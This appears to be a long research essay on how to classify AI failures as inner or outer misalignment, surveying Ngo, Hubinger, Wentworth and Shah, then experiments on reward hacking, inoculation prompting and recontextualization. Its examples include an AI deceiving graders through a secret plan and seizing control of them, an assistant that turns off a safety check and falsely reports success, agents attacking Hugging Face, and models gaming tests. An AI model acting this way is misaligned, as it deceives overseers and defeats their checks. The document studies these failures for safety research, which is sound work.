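The test closest to the 2019 definitions compares three objectives. The ideal objective is what the designers have in mind, the design objective is what they use to train the system, and the revealed objective is whatever best describes the system's behavior. Outer misalignment is a gap between the ideal and design objectives, and inner misalignment is a gap between the design and revealed objectives. The simplest version of the test in Richard Ngo's *Outer vs inner misalignment* applies the original reward function to the misbehavior. When a competent system does something undesirable, the failure is outer if the behavior would earn high reward and inner if it would earn low reward.

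Whether the pull-request AI's failure is inner or outer depends on the design objective. If the objective was the programmers' opinion of how well a pull request provides the requested feature, useless print statements score badly and the failure is inner. If it was the probability that a programmer merges the pull request, the AI has done extremely well and the failure is outer. Training doesn't distinguish the two objectives, because the programmers merged exactly the pull requests they found useful. To classify the failure, we have to decide what reward the AI would have received in a situation that never came up in training.

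CoinRun doesn't have this problem, because its reward function is a program that gives 10 points for the coin wherever the coin is. One commenter on Shah's quiz argued that developers can often find out in other cases too, by running the reward model on the new situation or asking the people who label data. But Shah accepted the same commenter's more serious objection, that a reward the AI never received had no influence on what it learned. Suppose the developers had written a rule before training that forced merges earn nothing. The failure would then count as inner. It would count as outer if they had written the opposite rule, even though the AI would be the same.

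Ngo also thinks some failures fit neither category. If an agent learns to hack the hardware that delivers its reward, he calls this a tampering failure. He allows that manipulating human supervisors could count as tampering, though for most purposes he treats it like any other misbehavior. An AI that imprisons the people who grade it could plausibly count as a tampering failure too.

A different test uses only the feedback the system actually received. The failure is outer if that feedback was bad, and inner if the feedback was good but the system generalized badly from it. This avoids guessing about rewards in unseen situations, but it still requires some guesses about how actions the AI could have taken in training, but didn't, would have been graded. For example, we might have to guess how the programmers would have graded a pull request that left out a requested feature to avoid a security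 hole.

The test also has a practical advantage, because its two labels correspond to different repairs. Developers can correct bad feedback, and they can respond to bad generalization by varying the training situations or changing the inductive bias. With the objectives test, an "outer" label might lead them to correct a reward that never affected the AI.

But they first have to decide what good feedback is. If it means rewarding good outputs and not bad ones, both scenarios are inner misalignment, because the programmers approved only useful pull requests. If it means rewarding good outputs only when the AI chose them for good reasons, the secret-plan scenario becomes outer misalignment, because the programmers rewarded pull requests that the AI wrote to deceive them. The farm scenario becomes ambiguous, since the story doesn't give the AI's reasons. So almost every researcher's answer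 to the secret-plan scenario is right under only one of the two meanings of "good feedback".

Ngo refines the objectives test by sorting failures according to whether their main cause was incorrect training rewards or inductive biases. To make this more precise, he suggests measuring how much developers would have needed to change the training rewards to prevent the failure. If correcting a few rewards would have been enough, the failure is clearly outer. If the training method was so strongly biased toward the misbehavior that it would have occurred under almost any rewards, the failure is clearly inner.

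The pull-request programmers made no mistakes, so there were no incorrect rewards to fix. If rewards can depend only on behavior, both scenarios therefore look like inner misalignment. But Ngo mentions speculative proposals to base rewards partly on a network's internal activity. If developers could detect the secret plan there and penalize it, changing the rewards might easily have prevented the farms, and the secret-plan scenario would be outer misalignment. Ngo acknowledges that this makes his definition "something of a moving target" and considers that an advantage, because an inner failure is easier to see and fix if developers can turn it into an outer one.

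Evan Hubinger described another test in the discussion under John Wentworth's *“Inner Alignment Failures” Which Are Actually Outer Alignment Failures* (2020). Under this test, a reward function is outer aligned if, given perfect optimization and unlimited data, every model that is optimal for it is aligned. Unlimited data includes every situation the model will encounter in use, so the test doesn't depend on how the model generalizes to new situations.

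To apply this test, we again need to know whether forced merges earn reward. If they do, building human farms is one of the best possible policies, so the reward function fails the test. If they earn nothing, the reward function may pass, and the fault lies in what the AI learned. Hubinger always counts deception as an inner failure, because a deceptive model has to misbehave on some data point, and with unlimited data that point would be part of training. This argument holds only if the reward function penalizes the misbehavior when it happens.

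The table applies all four tests to the quiz. The results for Ngo's and Hubinger's tests take some interpretation, since both are general definitions.

| Test | Farm scenario | Secret-plan scenario | What we have to choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare the objectives | Outer if forced merges count, inner if not | Outer if forced merges count, inner if not | The reward in situations that never came up |
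| Was the feedback on the training data bad? | Inner, or ambiguous if reasons matter | Inner, or outer if reasons matter | Whether good feedback must reward good reasons |
| How far would the rewards have to change? | Inner, or unclear if rewards can depend on internal activity | Inner, or outer if developers could easily detect and penalize the plan | Which changes to the rewards are possible |
| Is every reward-maximizing policy aligned? | No if forced merges count (outer), otherwise inner | No if forced merges count (outer), otherwise inner | How the reward extends to all possible data |

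If we make the same choice for both cases, no row supports the most common pair of answers, "outer" for the farm scenario and "inner" for the secret plan.

Shah suspects that people were using simpler cues. They may call a failure outer if the description is about training and inner if it is about the model's thinking. But in most failures, training produced a bad model that then did some thinking, so both descriptions fit. Or they may treat deception as a sign of an inner failure. Shah thinks deception would occur in the vast majority of catastrophes caused by misaligned AI, so it wouldn't be a very useful way to divide them. Deception also doesn't depend on where a bad goal came from. An AI that learned to want merges because its reward counted merges could have just as much reason to hide this as an AI that learned the same goal from perfect feedback.

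### Goals and further training

Ngo mostly thinks about alignment in terms of what a policy is trying to achieve, and he applies his causal test there too. He defines a policy's goals as internal representations of outcome features that correlate strongly with how the policy values those outcomes. A final goal keeps this correlation when the other features are held constant, while an instrumental goal mostly loses it because the policy values that feature as a means to something else. In the secret-plan scenario, writing useful pull requests is an instrumental goal. A policy is misaligned if its final goals correlate poorly with human preferences, and the misalignment is outer to the extent that different training rewards could have prevented those goals.

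Researchers would need to look inside a network to use this definition, which they can do only to a limited extent. Ngo cites a game-playing policy in which DeepMind found neurons that responded to important events, such as a teammate holding the flag, but he notes that nobody knows exactly how these representations influence the policy's behavior. A policy with no such goals is neither aligned nor misaligned under this definition, so the definition might not cover a policy that has only learned a set of bad habits.

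Ngo expects very capable policies to be strongly biased toward misaligned goals, which would make many of their failures cases of inner misalignment. One of his reasons is that a policy with any of many bad goals could earn as much reward as a well-meaning policy by behaving deceptively. Another is that a policy that can do many tasks could extend its goals to unfamiliar tasks in many ways, and developers have little control over which it takes. He is writing about future systems and doesn't estimate how strong the bias would be.

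The label can also depend on when we ask the question. Ngo expects advanced systems to keep learning while in use. If further rewards could quickly have changed a policy's goals, he mainly blames the choice of those rewards for a bad outcome, and calls this an online outer failure. If new feedback doesn't easily change the goals, we have to consider earlier training. The failure is still outer if better rewards then could have prevented it, but the bias might have been too strong for any rewards to overcome. He doesn't think it matters much whether the cutoff for "quickly" is 10, 1,000 or 100,000 training updates, because he is describing a spectrum.

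How quickly the policy can do lasting damage matters too. If a bad outcome takes many steps, better feedback has time to change the policy's goals. Building human farms might take many steps, but disabling human control of the training process might take only a few. After that, even very good feedback would probably come too late.

### Wentworth and Hubinger on unfamiliar situations

Wentworth argues that if optimization succeeds, any failure to generalize from training to use is an outer failure. He writes the best policy in reinforcement learning as

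π* = arg max_π E_train[Σ rₜ]

where rₜ is the reward at time t, and the average is over the training distribution. Suppose training produces a policy that later acts against its designers. Either the policy was optimal in training or it wasn't. If it was, then the highest possible training score is compatible with bad behavior, so the objective was a poor proxy for what the designers wanted. If it wasn't, the learning algorithm failed to find the best policy.

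He illustrates this with evolution, which he treats as a training process that rewards reproduction. Wanting birth control pills would not have reduced reproduction in the ancestral environment, because there were no pills. He therefore counts birth control as an outer failure, since reproductive success in that environment was a poor guide to reproductive success today. Masturbation was always available and presumably wasted a little effort, so he counts it as an inner failure that better optimization would have removed.

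The argument also applies to deceptive models. If the pull-request AI earned as much as any policy could in training, the secret-plan scenario is an outer failure, though almost all of Shah's researchers answered otherwise. By the same reasoning, CoinRun becomes an outer failure instead of an inner one. Moving right earned about as much as getting the coin in the training levels, so training on those levels did not adequately specify the task.

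On this view, the only special danger from a model that runs its own search is that it might exploit weaknesses in the learning algorithm. Wentworth compares this to genes that bias inheritance in their own favor and persist even if they make the organism somewhat less fit. Perfect optimization would solve inner alignment, so the problem would be easy in principle, but it is hard in practice because nobody has a perfect optimizer.

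Ngo objected that this makes nearly every problem an outer one. Training can't include every situation that will come up in use, so any bad behavior in an unfamiliar situation counts as a fault in the training setup. Wentworth replied that the two environments don't have to be identical, as long as the training procedure is robust to the differences that matter. Another commenter pointed out that, under Wentworth's definition, even adding a 0 to every training input and a 1 to every input in use would be an outer failure, because a model could then score perfectly in training by being aligned only when it sees a 0.

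Hubinger replied that Wentworth had changed what outer alignment is about. Wentworth was judging the whole training process, including the choice of situations. Hubinger's definition applies only to the reward function, and it averages over all data, not just the training data. Under that definition CoinRun's reward is fine, because a policy that was optimal on every possible level would get the coin wherever it was.

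Wentworth then questioned whether "unlimited data" was precise enough. Suppose a model predicts cancer from medical scans, and a certain scan doesn't contain enough information to settle the diagnosis. To add numbers to his example, suppose 30% of patients with this scan have cancer at the hospital that supplied the training data, and 60% do at the hospital that will use the model. The best guess is "no cancer" at the first hospital and "cancer" at the second, so more data from the first won't teach the model the best guess for the second. Pooling data from both may not help either. If the scan is equally common at both hospitals, and a share w of the data comes from the second, the pooled cancer rate is 0.3 + 0.3w, which exceeds one half only if w is above two thirds. A model could therefore be trained on every situation it will ever meet and still learn the wrong answer, because the training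 data contained those situations in the wrong proportions.

Hubinger's answer for reinforcement learning was to require a policy that is optimal in the environment the model will actually encounter. This definition deals with the mix, and Wentworth accepted it as valid. However, the reward function must then have a value everywhere in that environment, and for graders like the pull-request programmers, someone has to supply the missing values. Defining outer alignment on the training distribution alone would avoid this problem, but another participant in the discussion pointed out that it would cause a different one. If a reward function gives 100 points for walking into lava but training contains no lava, an agent that later walks into lava whenever it can would count as both outer and inner aligned.

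By the end, Wentworth had concluded that he and Hubinger mostly disagreed about names. He restated his claim as

outer alignment + no generalization error + full optimization ⇒ alignment

and put generalization error in a category of its own. Hubinger agreed that such errors can happen whether or not the model runs an internal search, and added that outer and inner alignment don't cover every alignment problem. The restated claim seems right, and it is useful because it stops us from concluding that a model has an internal search merely because it generalized badly. The original labels seem less useful. If researchers called almost every failure in an unfamiliar situation outer, the word would no longer help them decide whether to correct the rewards or vary the training situations.

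The remaining choice is which failures the reward function should be expected to prevent. *On the confusion between inner and outer misalignment* uses the example of an AI that should not kidnap anyone. If the AI is general, it may seem that the reward function should rule out kidnapping, but if the AI has a narrow task, people feel they shouldn't have to mention kidnapping and expect training to produce a system that stays within its task. The essay proposes deciding in advance what the reward function has to cover and what the training process has to provide. Two teams could then agree on every fact about the pull-request AI and still label its failure differently, because one expected a reward for pull requests to rule out human farms and the other didn't.

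### Feedback that depends only on behavior

The best defense of the distinction came in a comment on Shah's quiz, and it covers systems whose reward depends only on what they do. The commenter calls it an outer failure when such a system does the wrong thing and is rewarded, and an inner failure when it does the right thing for the wrong reasons and is rewarded. The commenter also included the reverse mistakes, in which a system loses reward for doing the right thing or for having the right reasons.

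Both of Shah's scenarios are then inner misalignment, because the AI never got a reward in training for doing something the programmers didn't want.

The commenter drew the line here because, if the reward always matches the behavior designers want, no other reward based on behavior seems likely to do better. Any replacement would reward some bad behavior or fail to reward some good behavior. The designers can therefore stop looking for mistakes in the reward and work on something else, such as the training environment. With CoinRun, they would have learned not to try to fix the agent by changing the 10 points for the coin.

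This is a good argument for a limited claim. It gives "the reward was good" a meaning that developers can check against training records without guessing how captive programmers would have graded. Shah replied that the commenter was using the feedback test and defining good feedback as rewarding the right action, whatever the reasons. He agreed that this definition is consistent but thought it would be of little use for classifying failures, because most are a complicated mixture.

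The commenter also limited the claim to rewards based purely on behavior, which they thought were almost certainly a terrible plan. They thought developers should be discussing rewards that also depend on the AI's thoughts or motivations. Under those rewards, approving the right action done for the wrong reasons is a grading mistake, and the commenter agreed that "outer" and "inner" misalignment then stop being meaningful terms. Shah thought the terms could still have a meaning if good feedback had to encourage the right action for the right reasons, but both he and the commenter would then classify the secret-plan scenario differently than they do when only behavior counts.

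Another objection is to the idea that an AI only has to absorb a good reward. Many goals fit the same training rewards but imply different behavior in new situations, so "absorbing the reward" doesn't specify what the AI should want in those situations. This doesn't undermine the label "inner", but it means the label covers a very large problem, of which deliberate deception is only one part.

### When 1% of the feedback is wrong

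The quiz is unusually simple because the programmers never make a mistake. Suppose instead that the coding assistant trained on 10,000 graded programs, and 100 of the grades were wrong because the tests didn't catch programs that failed on an empty customer list. A company then asks the assistant to move the company's records to a new system, a job unlike anything in training. The assistant turns off a safety check that would have stopped the transfer and reports that everything went well.

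On a strict reading of the feedback test, this is an outer failure because some of the feedback was bad. But almost any large set of grades contains mistakes, so this reading would make nearly every failure outer. If we instead ignore small numbers of mistakes, we need a threshold. Shah asks how many pieces of bad feedback it would take for a failure to count as outer, and the definition doesn't give a number.

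The kind of mistake is more informative than the number. All 100 wrong grades rewarded programs that looked finished but weren't. The assistant did something similar when it turned off a check and reported success, so these grades are a more plausible cause than random misclicks would be. But the 9,900 correct grades also rewarded passing checks, and none of them showed the assistant that it should leave a check alone when the check gets in the way.

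To apply Ngo's test, investigators could correct the 100 grades, train the assistant again, and measure how often it still misbehaves on jobs like the transfer. Suppose the rate falls from 40% to 2%. Correcting a few grades was easy and had a large effect, so by Ngo's test the failure was outer.

Now suppose the investigators leave the wrong grades alone and add training tasks in which safety checks matter, and m again falls from 40% to 2%. Each repair alone removes 38 percentage points. The two reductions add up to 76 points, more than the original 40, because in this invented case the failure needed both the wrong grades and the narrow range of tasks. Neither was the main cause. Ngo's test classifies the failure as "outer" because it measures only the effect of changing the rewards, and a test that measured only the effect of changing the tasks would attribute the same failure to the tasks.

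Other results would be easier to interpret. If correcting the grades left m at 39% while broadening the tasks brought it down to 2%, the wrong grades would have mattered very little. If only correcting the grades helped, the wrong grades would be the obvious cause. Investigators therefore have to find out whether a failure has a main cause, and Shah thinks it often doesn't.

Ngo suggests that techniques for tracing a model's outputs to particular training examples might help. These techniques, known as training-data attribution, try to estimate how an output would change if a given example had been different or missing. Developers can't retrain a large model 10,000 times, so they would need estimates for most examples and could retrain only for the most important questions.

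Looking at examples one at a time could be misleading. Suppose any 20 of the 100 wrong grades would have been enough to teach the assistant its habit. If investigators correct only one, the assistant still learns the habit from the other 99, so each wrong grade appears to have no influence, even though correcting all 100 would remove the habit. Investigators would have to examine groups of related examples, which they could do only if they already had some idea what the examples had in common.

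Reinforcement learning makes this even harder. The assistant's early rewards affect which programs it writes later, and so which grades it receives. A wrong grade in the first hour might lead to thousands of correct-looking grades for programs that the assistant would not otherwise have written. Deleting the early grade from the final record would not show what would have happened without it. The 1% figure also doesn't measure how often the assistant was exploiting the gap by the end.

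Even a perfect measurement of the wrong grades' influence would not fully explain the failure, because inductive bias also affects how a model generalizes from those grades. A model trained with another method might have learned from the same grades only to skip empty lists, without extending the lesson to safety checks. Ngo makes the same point when he says that rewards and inductive biases both contribute to every action a policy takes.

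### Tracing failures in real systems

OpenAI traced a harmless but odd habit in ChatGPT to a reward signal. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, the models began mentioning goblins, gremlins and similar creatures with GPT-5.1, and mentions of "goblin" rose by 175 percent after its launch. OpenAI had been training a "Nerdy" personality that users could choose, and one of the reward signals accidentally favored creature metaphors. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5 percent of responses but 66.7 percent of the goblin mentions, which is about 78 times as many mentions per response as in all other modes combined.

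This difference is strong evidence about where the habit came from, since a cause that affected every mode equally would not have produced it. By Ngo's test, the habit began as an outer failure, because removing a single reward signal would probably have prevented it.

The Decoder reports that a feedback loop during training spread the habit of mentioning goblins and similar creatures beyond the Nerdy personality. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* adds that GPT-5.5 never launched with that personality, yet it mentioned the creatures more than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin" in the data it had used to fine-tune GPT-5.5, and later found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons there too. So the model could also have learned the habit by imitating examples, whatever its rewards were.

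OpenAI removed the reward signal and also filtered creature words out of the training data. Doing both was a sensible way to reduce mentions of goblins, but it means we can't tell from the fix how much of the later habit came from each source. The problem's origin can fairly be called "outer", but the term poorly describes how the problem reached GPT-5.5.

OpenAI could count mentions of goblins and search the rewards and training data. Investigators have more trouble when they also need to know why a model acted as it did. Anthropic describes examining what a model seemed to believe, which alternatives it had, what it wrote in its reasoning, and how its behavior changed in similar runs or when researchers removed part of the setup. Its researchers are cautious about the written reasoning because it may not reflect how the model reached its decision. This evidence can help distinguish an ordinary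 mistake from a deliberate violation, and the two call for different safeguards.

But we can know a model's motive without knowing what in training caused it. If the coding assistant turned off the safety check because it wanted a good grade, it could have learned to want that from the 100 wrong grades or from the 9,900 correct ones. In July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the agents seemed mainly to want to understand how their test's scorer worked. Their behavior alone doesn't show what in training caused them to want this.

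METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had already proposed what a fuller investigation should include, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Independent researchers would run the models involved and try to reproduce the behavior in similar situations. They would also use automated classifiers to find and count similar incidents in the training data, and check whether particular reinforcement learning runs had strengthened the behavior. METR also recommends ablations, in which researchers remove part of the training data and see how the behavior changes.

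These methods could provide much of the evidence Ngo's test requires. If the classifiers flagged many training runs in which an agent had tampered with a scorer and earned reward for it, flawed rewards would be a likely cause, and an ablation could check whether the failure depended on them. If the classifiers flagged none, investigators would have more reason to look at generalization, although the classifiers might have missed successful cheating for the same reasons the graders did. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months. It also wants investigators to ask whether the developer's planned fixes would reliably remove the cause, which they can study without first agreeing on whether the failure is outer or inner.

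## Experiments that change one factor and hold the other fixed

Researchers who train their own models can test what would have happened under different training, while investigators who study a failure after the fact have to estimate it. If flawed feedback and bad generalization are separate causes, a model trained on a flawed reward should sometimes turn out well when researchers change something other than the reward, and a model trained on correct feedback should sometimes turn out badly.

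CoinRun meets the second condition, since the agent learned the wrong goal from a correct reward. When Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment, they fixed the problem without changing the reward. They placed the coin anywhere in the last fifth of each training level, and the agent then went for coins wherever they were in a level.

For language models, Jose and Stastny tried three of the four combinations of good or bad feedback with good or bad results, using the same model and coding problems. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025) give an example of the fourth, good feedback with bad results, in which training a model on honest answers made it cheat more.

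| | Model behaves well afterwards | Model behaves badly afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Correct feedback | Jose and Stastny: loopholes closed. CoinRun: coin in varied places | Azarbal and colleagues: honest answers only. CoinRun: coin always at the end |
| Flawed feedback | Jose and Stastny: loopholes open, prompt permits hacking | Jose and Stastny: loopholes open, no permission in the prompt |

So neither kind of feedback determines the outcome by itself. The top right cell comes from other models and other tasks, so a single experiment covering all four cells would be stronger evidence. "Behaves well" also overstates how well the model in the bottom left cell behaved, because it did well on tests of misalignment but exploited the loopholes in training just as the other model did.

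### The same flaw with a different prompt

The two models in the bottom row differed only in their prompts. One prompt had an extra line describing reward hacking as aligned behavior in this case. This is inoculation prompting, which means asking for or permitting an unwanted behavior in the training prompt so that the model does not adopt it when the request is absent.

The coding assistant's grader never tests an empty customer list. In ordinary training, the developers prompt the assistant to write a program that merges duplicate records, the assistant submits one that fails on an empty list, and the grader gives it a score of 1. To inoculate the assistant, the developers add a sentence to the prompt saying that the program only needs to pass the tests. The tests, the program and the score stay the same. After training, the developers remove the sentence.

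Telling the model in the prompt that it may cheat is meant to change what the reward strengthens. Without that permission, a model that cheats gives its user something other than what the user asked for, and training makes it more like an assistant that does so. If emergent misalignment comes from a model taking on the character of a cheat in this way, permission should prevent it, because the model is then doing what the prompt allows.

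Two groups tested this independently in October 2025. Both used supervised fine-tuning, with example answers in place of a reward. This makes the comparison cleaner because the example answers stay the same when the prompt changes. In reinforcement learning, changing the prompt also changes the model's answers, and therefore its rewards.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) first tested a harmless case by fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on math questions answered in Spanish and in capital letters. The model then used both in ordinary conversation. When every training prompt included "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English, though still often in capitals. Asking for capitals instead had the opposite effect. In another test, half of the training answers were in Spanish and half in French. The researchers added the Spanish instruction only to the Spanish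 half, and the trained model reliably answered in French.

They then used three datasets that cause emergent misalignment: insecure code, Taylor and colleagues' examples of harmless cheating, and a new set of unpopular tastes in art and music, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts greatly reduced broad misalignment for all three. But the models kept the narrow behaviors they were trained on. The model trained on insecure code still wrote insecure code when tested without the prompt, possibly because the prompt described malice and not faulty code.

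Tan and colleagues tested whether any change of prompt between training and use would help. They tried a placebo that closely resembled an effective prompt but didn't mention errors in the code, and a meaningless string of symbols. Neither prevented emergent misalignment.

In a separate paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent the narrow habit itself. They fine-tuned Qwen-2-7B on Python solutions that all cheated by returning the value the visible test expected. When the training prompts included an instruction to write code that passed only that test, the model later cheated less and solved more problems than a model trained on the same solutions with neutral prompts. With two of the four inoculation prompts, it did better than before training, although the fine-tuning data contained no honest solutions. The dishonest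 solutions probably still taught it Python syntax and how to follow instructions.

Unrelated instructions, such as not to write C# code, worked much worse. So did the obvious easier alternative of training with neutral prompts and asking for a general solution only at the end.

In two of the other settings that Wichers and colleagues tried, the training answers were correct. One used restaurant reviews with true scores, chosen so that every review mentioning ambiance had a high score and every other review had a low one. A model could learn to judge the food and service, or just to look for mentions of ambiance. When the researchers stated in the training prompt that reviews about ambiance score higher, the model relied on this pattern much less afterwards. In the other setting, the user always proposed a correct answer to a math problem, so agreeing with the user was always right. Most prompts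 stating that the user was correct made the model less likely to agree with mistaken users later. The feedback was ambiguous in both settings, as in CoinRun, so inoculation prompting can change what a model learns even when there are no grading errors.

### Why a sentence could make this difference

Tan and colleagues suggest that training changes a model less when the model was already more likely to give the training answers. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a model cheats in 1% of its attempts, so the odds of cheating are 1 to 99, and training on dishonest answers continues until it cheats 99% of the time. Training has to multiply the odds by 99 × 99 = 9,801.

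Suppose an inoculation prompt makes the model cheat 90% of the time before training starts. The odds begin at 9 to 1, so training multiplies them by only 11 to reach 99 to 1. Even if that whole change carries over to ordinary prompts, the odds on those prompts rise from 1/99 to 11/99, and the model cheats 10% of the time instead of 99%. By the same calculation, a weaker prompt that makes the model cheat half the time before training would leave it cheating 50% of the time on ordinary prompts.

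The calculation implies that a prompt protects better if it produces more of the unwanted behavior before training. Wichers and colleagues found this in four of five comparisons, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90. The exception was Qwen-2-7B, the model trained on the dishonest Python solutions. None of the inoculation prompts made it cheat before training, yet they worked. So lower surprise at the start can't be the whole explanation. A model might also learn during training to connect cheating with the sentence that permits it.

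The prompt's effect also depends on what the model already associates with it. Tan and colleagues taught a small model that a character called Bob speaks Spanish, then trained it on capitalized Spanish answers with the prompt "You are Bob". The prompt inoculated the model against Spanish about as well as a direct instruction to speak Spanish. A similar attempt with Alice, a character who wrote in capitals, had a weaker effect.

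### Inoculation with reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is a harder test because the model acts on the permissive prompt and may start hacking sooner. *Countdown-Code* reports a clear success in two small Qwen models. They exploited a loophole in nearly every attempt when the training prompt included an added line, and almost entirely stopped when the researchers removed the line.

Jose and Stastny looked at broader misconduct, with five training runs for each condition. Their inoculated models hacked, but had misalignment scores very similar to those of models that never learned to hack. Models that hacked without inoculation scored worse than non-hacking models on most of the ten measures, not only on Monitor Disruption, the blackmail story. They also report that Anthropic found inoculation prompting to be the most reliable of the remedies it tried in its 2025 study.

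The UK AI Security Institute got a different result. Golechha and colleagues trained Olmo-7B six times, with a different prompt ending each time. Some endings asked for or allowed hacking, while others forbade it or called it misaligned. The model learned to hack in all six runs, soonest when the prompt asked for it and latest when told not to. But runs with inoculation prompts had the highest rates of misconduct on Monitor Disruption and Frame Colleague.

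This is a failure to replicate, but the evidence is weak. The researchers ran each ending only once, so ordinary variation between runs could have hidden a benefit. They also penalized the model for drifting from the original model, and later found that removing this penalty could produce more misalignment, so there may have been too little misconduct for any remedy to reduce.

Jose and Stastny also tried to teach the model the reframing before reinforcement learning began. They fine-tuned it on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behavior because it helps developers find and fix weaknesses. Afterwards the model described reward hacking favorably, defended this view in debates and approved more of its own hacks, so a developer who interviewed it would have thought the inoculation had worked.

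After reinforcement learning, however, these models were more misaligned than models that had not seen the documents. Their scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across four runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 across five runs for the others. If the documents made no difference, the probability of a complete separation like this would be about 0.008, because there are 126 ways to divide nine runs into groups of four and five. The models that had seen the documents also learned to hack faster, so hacking was presumably less surprising to them, but this didn't protect them from misalignment. Jose and Stastny suspect that the documents strengthened the existing link between reward hacking and misalignment. The reward had the same flaws for both groups, so this is another case in which the result changed while the flaws stayed fixed, but here it changed for the worse.

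### What inoculation leaves behind

A model that has learned to misbehave only when the prompt allows it may also misbehave under similar prompts. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Conditional misalignment*, using GPT-4.1 models that had learned to write insecure code under the "malicious, evil assistant" prompt. The models did well with no system prompt, but gave misaligned answers when the prompt told them to be direct and honest, or to seek the truth as far as possible. Neither the original model nor models trained on secure code did this.

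A cue can bring the behavior back even if it means the opposite of the original prompt. Dubiński and colleagues trained models on a dataset that leads them to adopt Hitler's identity in response to a certain format, and inoculated them with a prompt asking for an unexpected character in role-play. In that format, models without inoculation gave his name 31% of the time. Nine of ten inoculated models almost never did so without a system prompt, but the rate was close to 100% with the inoculation prompt. An instruction never to adopt unexpected characters also brought the name back at a substantial rate.

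These examples may overstate the problem for reinforcement learning, where a model learns from its own answers. Dubiński and colleagues also trained GPT-4.1 to give false answers to trivia questions. When shown the exact inoculation prompt, GPT-4.1 later gave misaligned responses to unrelated questions 11.6% of the time if it had written the training answers itself, compared with 21.6% if another model had written them. Prompts with similar or opposite meanings had no observed effect on the model trained on its own answers. Training on its own answers also helped DeepSeek-V3.1 substantially, but not Qwen3-32B.

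Inoculation prompting has other drawbacks. Wichers and colleagues found that two of the six models they tested became more likely to follow instructions requesting the unwanted behavior. When they added inoculation prompts to Reddit data that didn't need them, the model got worse at following instructions in general, though the same test on coding data showed no loss. Small changes in wording can also affect how well the method works. In the math setting, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked far better than the same sentence beginning with "Respond". Preliminary results in two settings suggested that longer training may weaken the protection.

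### Honest answers that taught cheating

Azarbal and colleagues corrected the feedback and looked for any problem that remained. They gave GPT-4o-mini coding problems that each had several test cases, one of them wrong. A program could pass every test only by treating the wrong case specially, which they counted as a hack.

They produced the training data in four steps:

1. They told GPT-4o-mini to pass the tests even if it had to special-case its solution, and warned that otherwise it would get no reward. It hacked 28% of the time.
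2. They generated ten answers to each problem and used a language model as a judge to select ones that didn't hack.
3. They filtered out any remaining hacks and checked the data by hand, which turned up two or three that the judge had missed. This left 146 examples.
4. They removed the instruction to pass the tests at all costs, and fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on the honest answers with the more innocent prompt.

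On new problems of the same kind, the trained model hacked significantly more than the original. It hacked nearly as much as a model trained only on hacks with the original instruction left in. As a control, the researchers trained another model on the same honest answers but kept the instruction, and that model hacked less than it had before training. Since the answers were identical, the labels can't explain why the two models' hacking rates moved in opposite directions.

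The reasoning before each answer, which was also in the training data, probably explains this result. The model mentioned the test cases in half of its reasoning passages, stated an intention to pass them in 32%, and pointed out an incorrect test in 20%. In one example, it considers adding a condition to satisfy the incorrect test and then writes the honest program. Without the instruction in the prompt, nothing accounted for this focus on the tests, so the model learned to focus on them unprompted. Turner sees the result as support for his view that reward strengthens the computations that led to it, not just the behavior it was meant to encourage.

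Training on the same answers increased hacking in GPT-4o but reduced it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already hacked at high rates. One commenter suggested that those two models had little left to learn about considering a hack and more to learn from seeing honest answers. However, all of the models hacked more than they did when the instruction stayed in the training prompt. This makes it unlikely that the whole effect came from hidden signals that only a copy of the same model could pick up.

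The experiment did not include training on the programs without the reasoning, which would have been a useful control. If hacking still rose in that case, the explanation above would be wrong or incomplete. Azarbal and colleagues also write that their setup is almost certainly not how leading models learned to hack. They used supervised fine-tuning on a small dataset and deliberately created the mismatch between prompts.

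Whether the feedback in the coding experiment was perfect depends on what counts as perfect feedback. The final answers were all good, but the training rewarded reasoning that leaned toward hacking. If feedback should reward the right action only when the model takes it for the right reasons, some of these labels were wrong. CoinRun is therefore a less disputable example of a correct reward producing a wrong goal. The coding experiment also shows that the problem can appear on the same kind of task as in training, not only in unfamiliar situations.

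### Recontextualization

The perfect-labels experiment generated answers with one prompt and trained on them with a more innocent one. Doing the reverse can reduce hacking. The model answers an ordinary prompt, the grader scores the answer as usual, and training then updates the model as if the prompt had permitted hacking. Researchers call changing the prompt between answering and training "recontextualization."

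| Procedure | Prompt when the model answers | Prompt when training updates it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | Ordinary | Ordinary |
| Inoculation with reinforcement learning | Permits hacking | Permits hacking |
| Recontextualization to reduce hacking | Ordinary | Permits hacking |
| Perfect-labels experiment | Encourages hacking | Ordinary |

This could avoid one drawback of inoculation, because the model never sees the permission while choosing what to do, so it has no extra reason to explore hacks. If it hacks anyway and earns reward, the update connects the hack with a prompt that allows it. If it answers honestly, the update teaches it to be honest even when it has permission to cheat.

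Azarbal, Gillioz and colleagues tested the approach in reinforcement learning in *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification* (2025). According to Tan and colleagues, the tests showed that it can reduce the exploitation of flawed rewards. It might also have a drawback, since the model trains on answers it would have been less likely to give under the substituted prompt. Dubiński and colleagues found that conditional misalignment increased as the training answers became less like what the model itself would have written, although they studied imitation rather than this procedure.

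### Is the prompt part of the specification?

One objection is that these methods don't hold the flaw fixed, because developers specify a task through the prompt as well as the reward. Let x be a prompt that asks for a correct program, and x′ one that asks only for a program that passes the tests. The grader gives a hack a score of 1 under either prompt. That score is wrong under x, where the developers would want 0, but right under x′, where the hack is what they asked for. Replacing x with x′ therefore removes the grading mistake from the training data. On this reading, inoculation fixes the outer misalignment, and the models in the bottom left cell of the first table belong in the top left.

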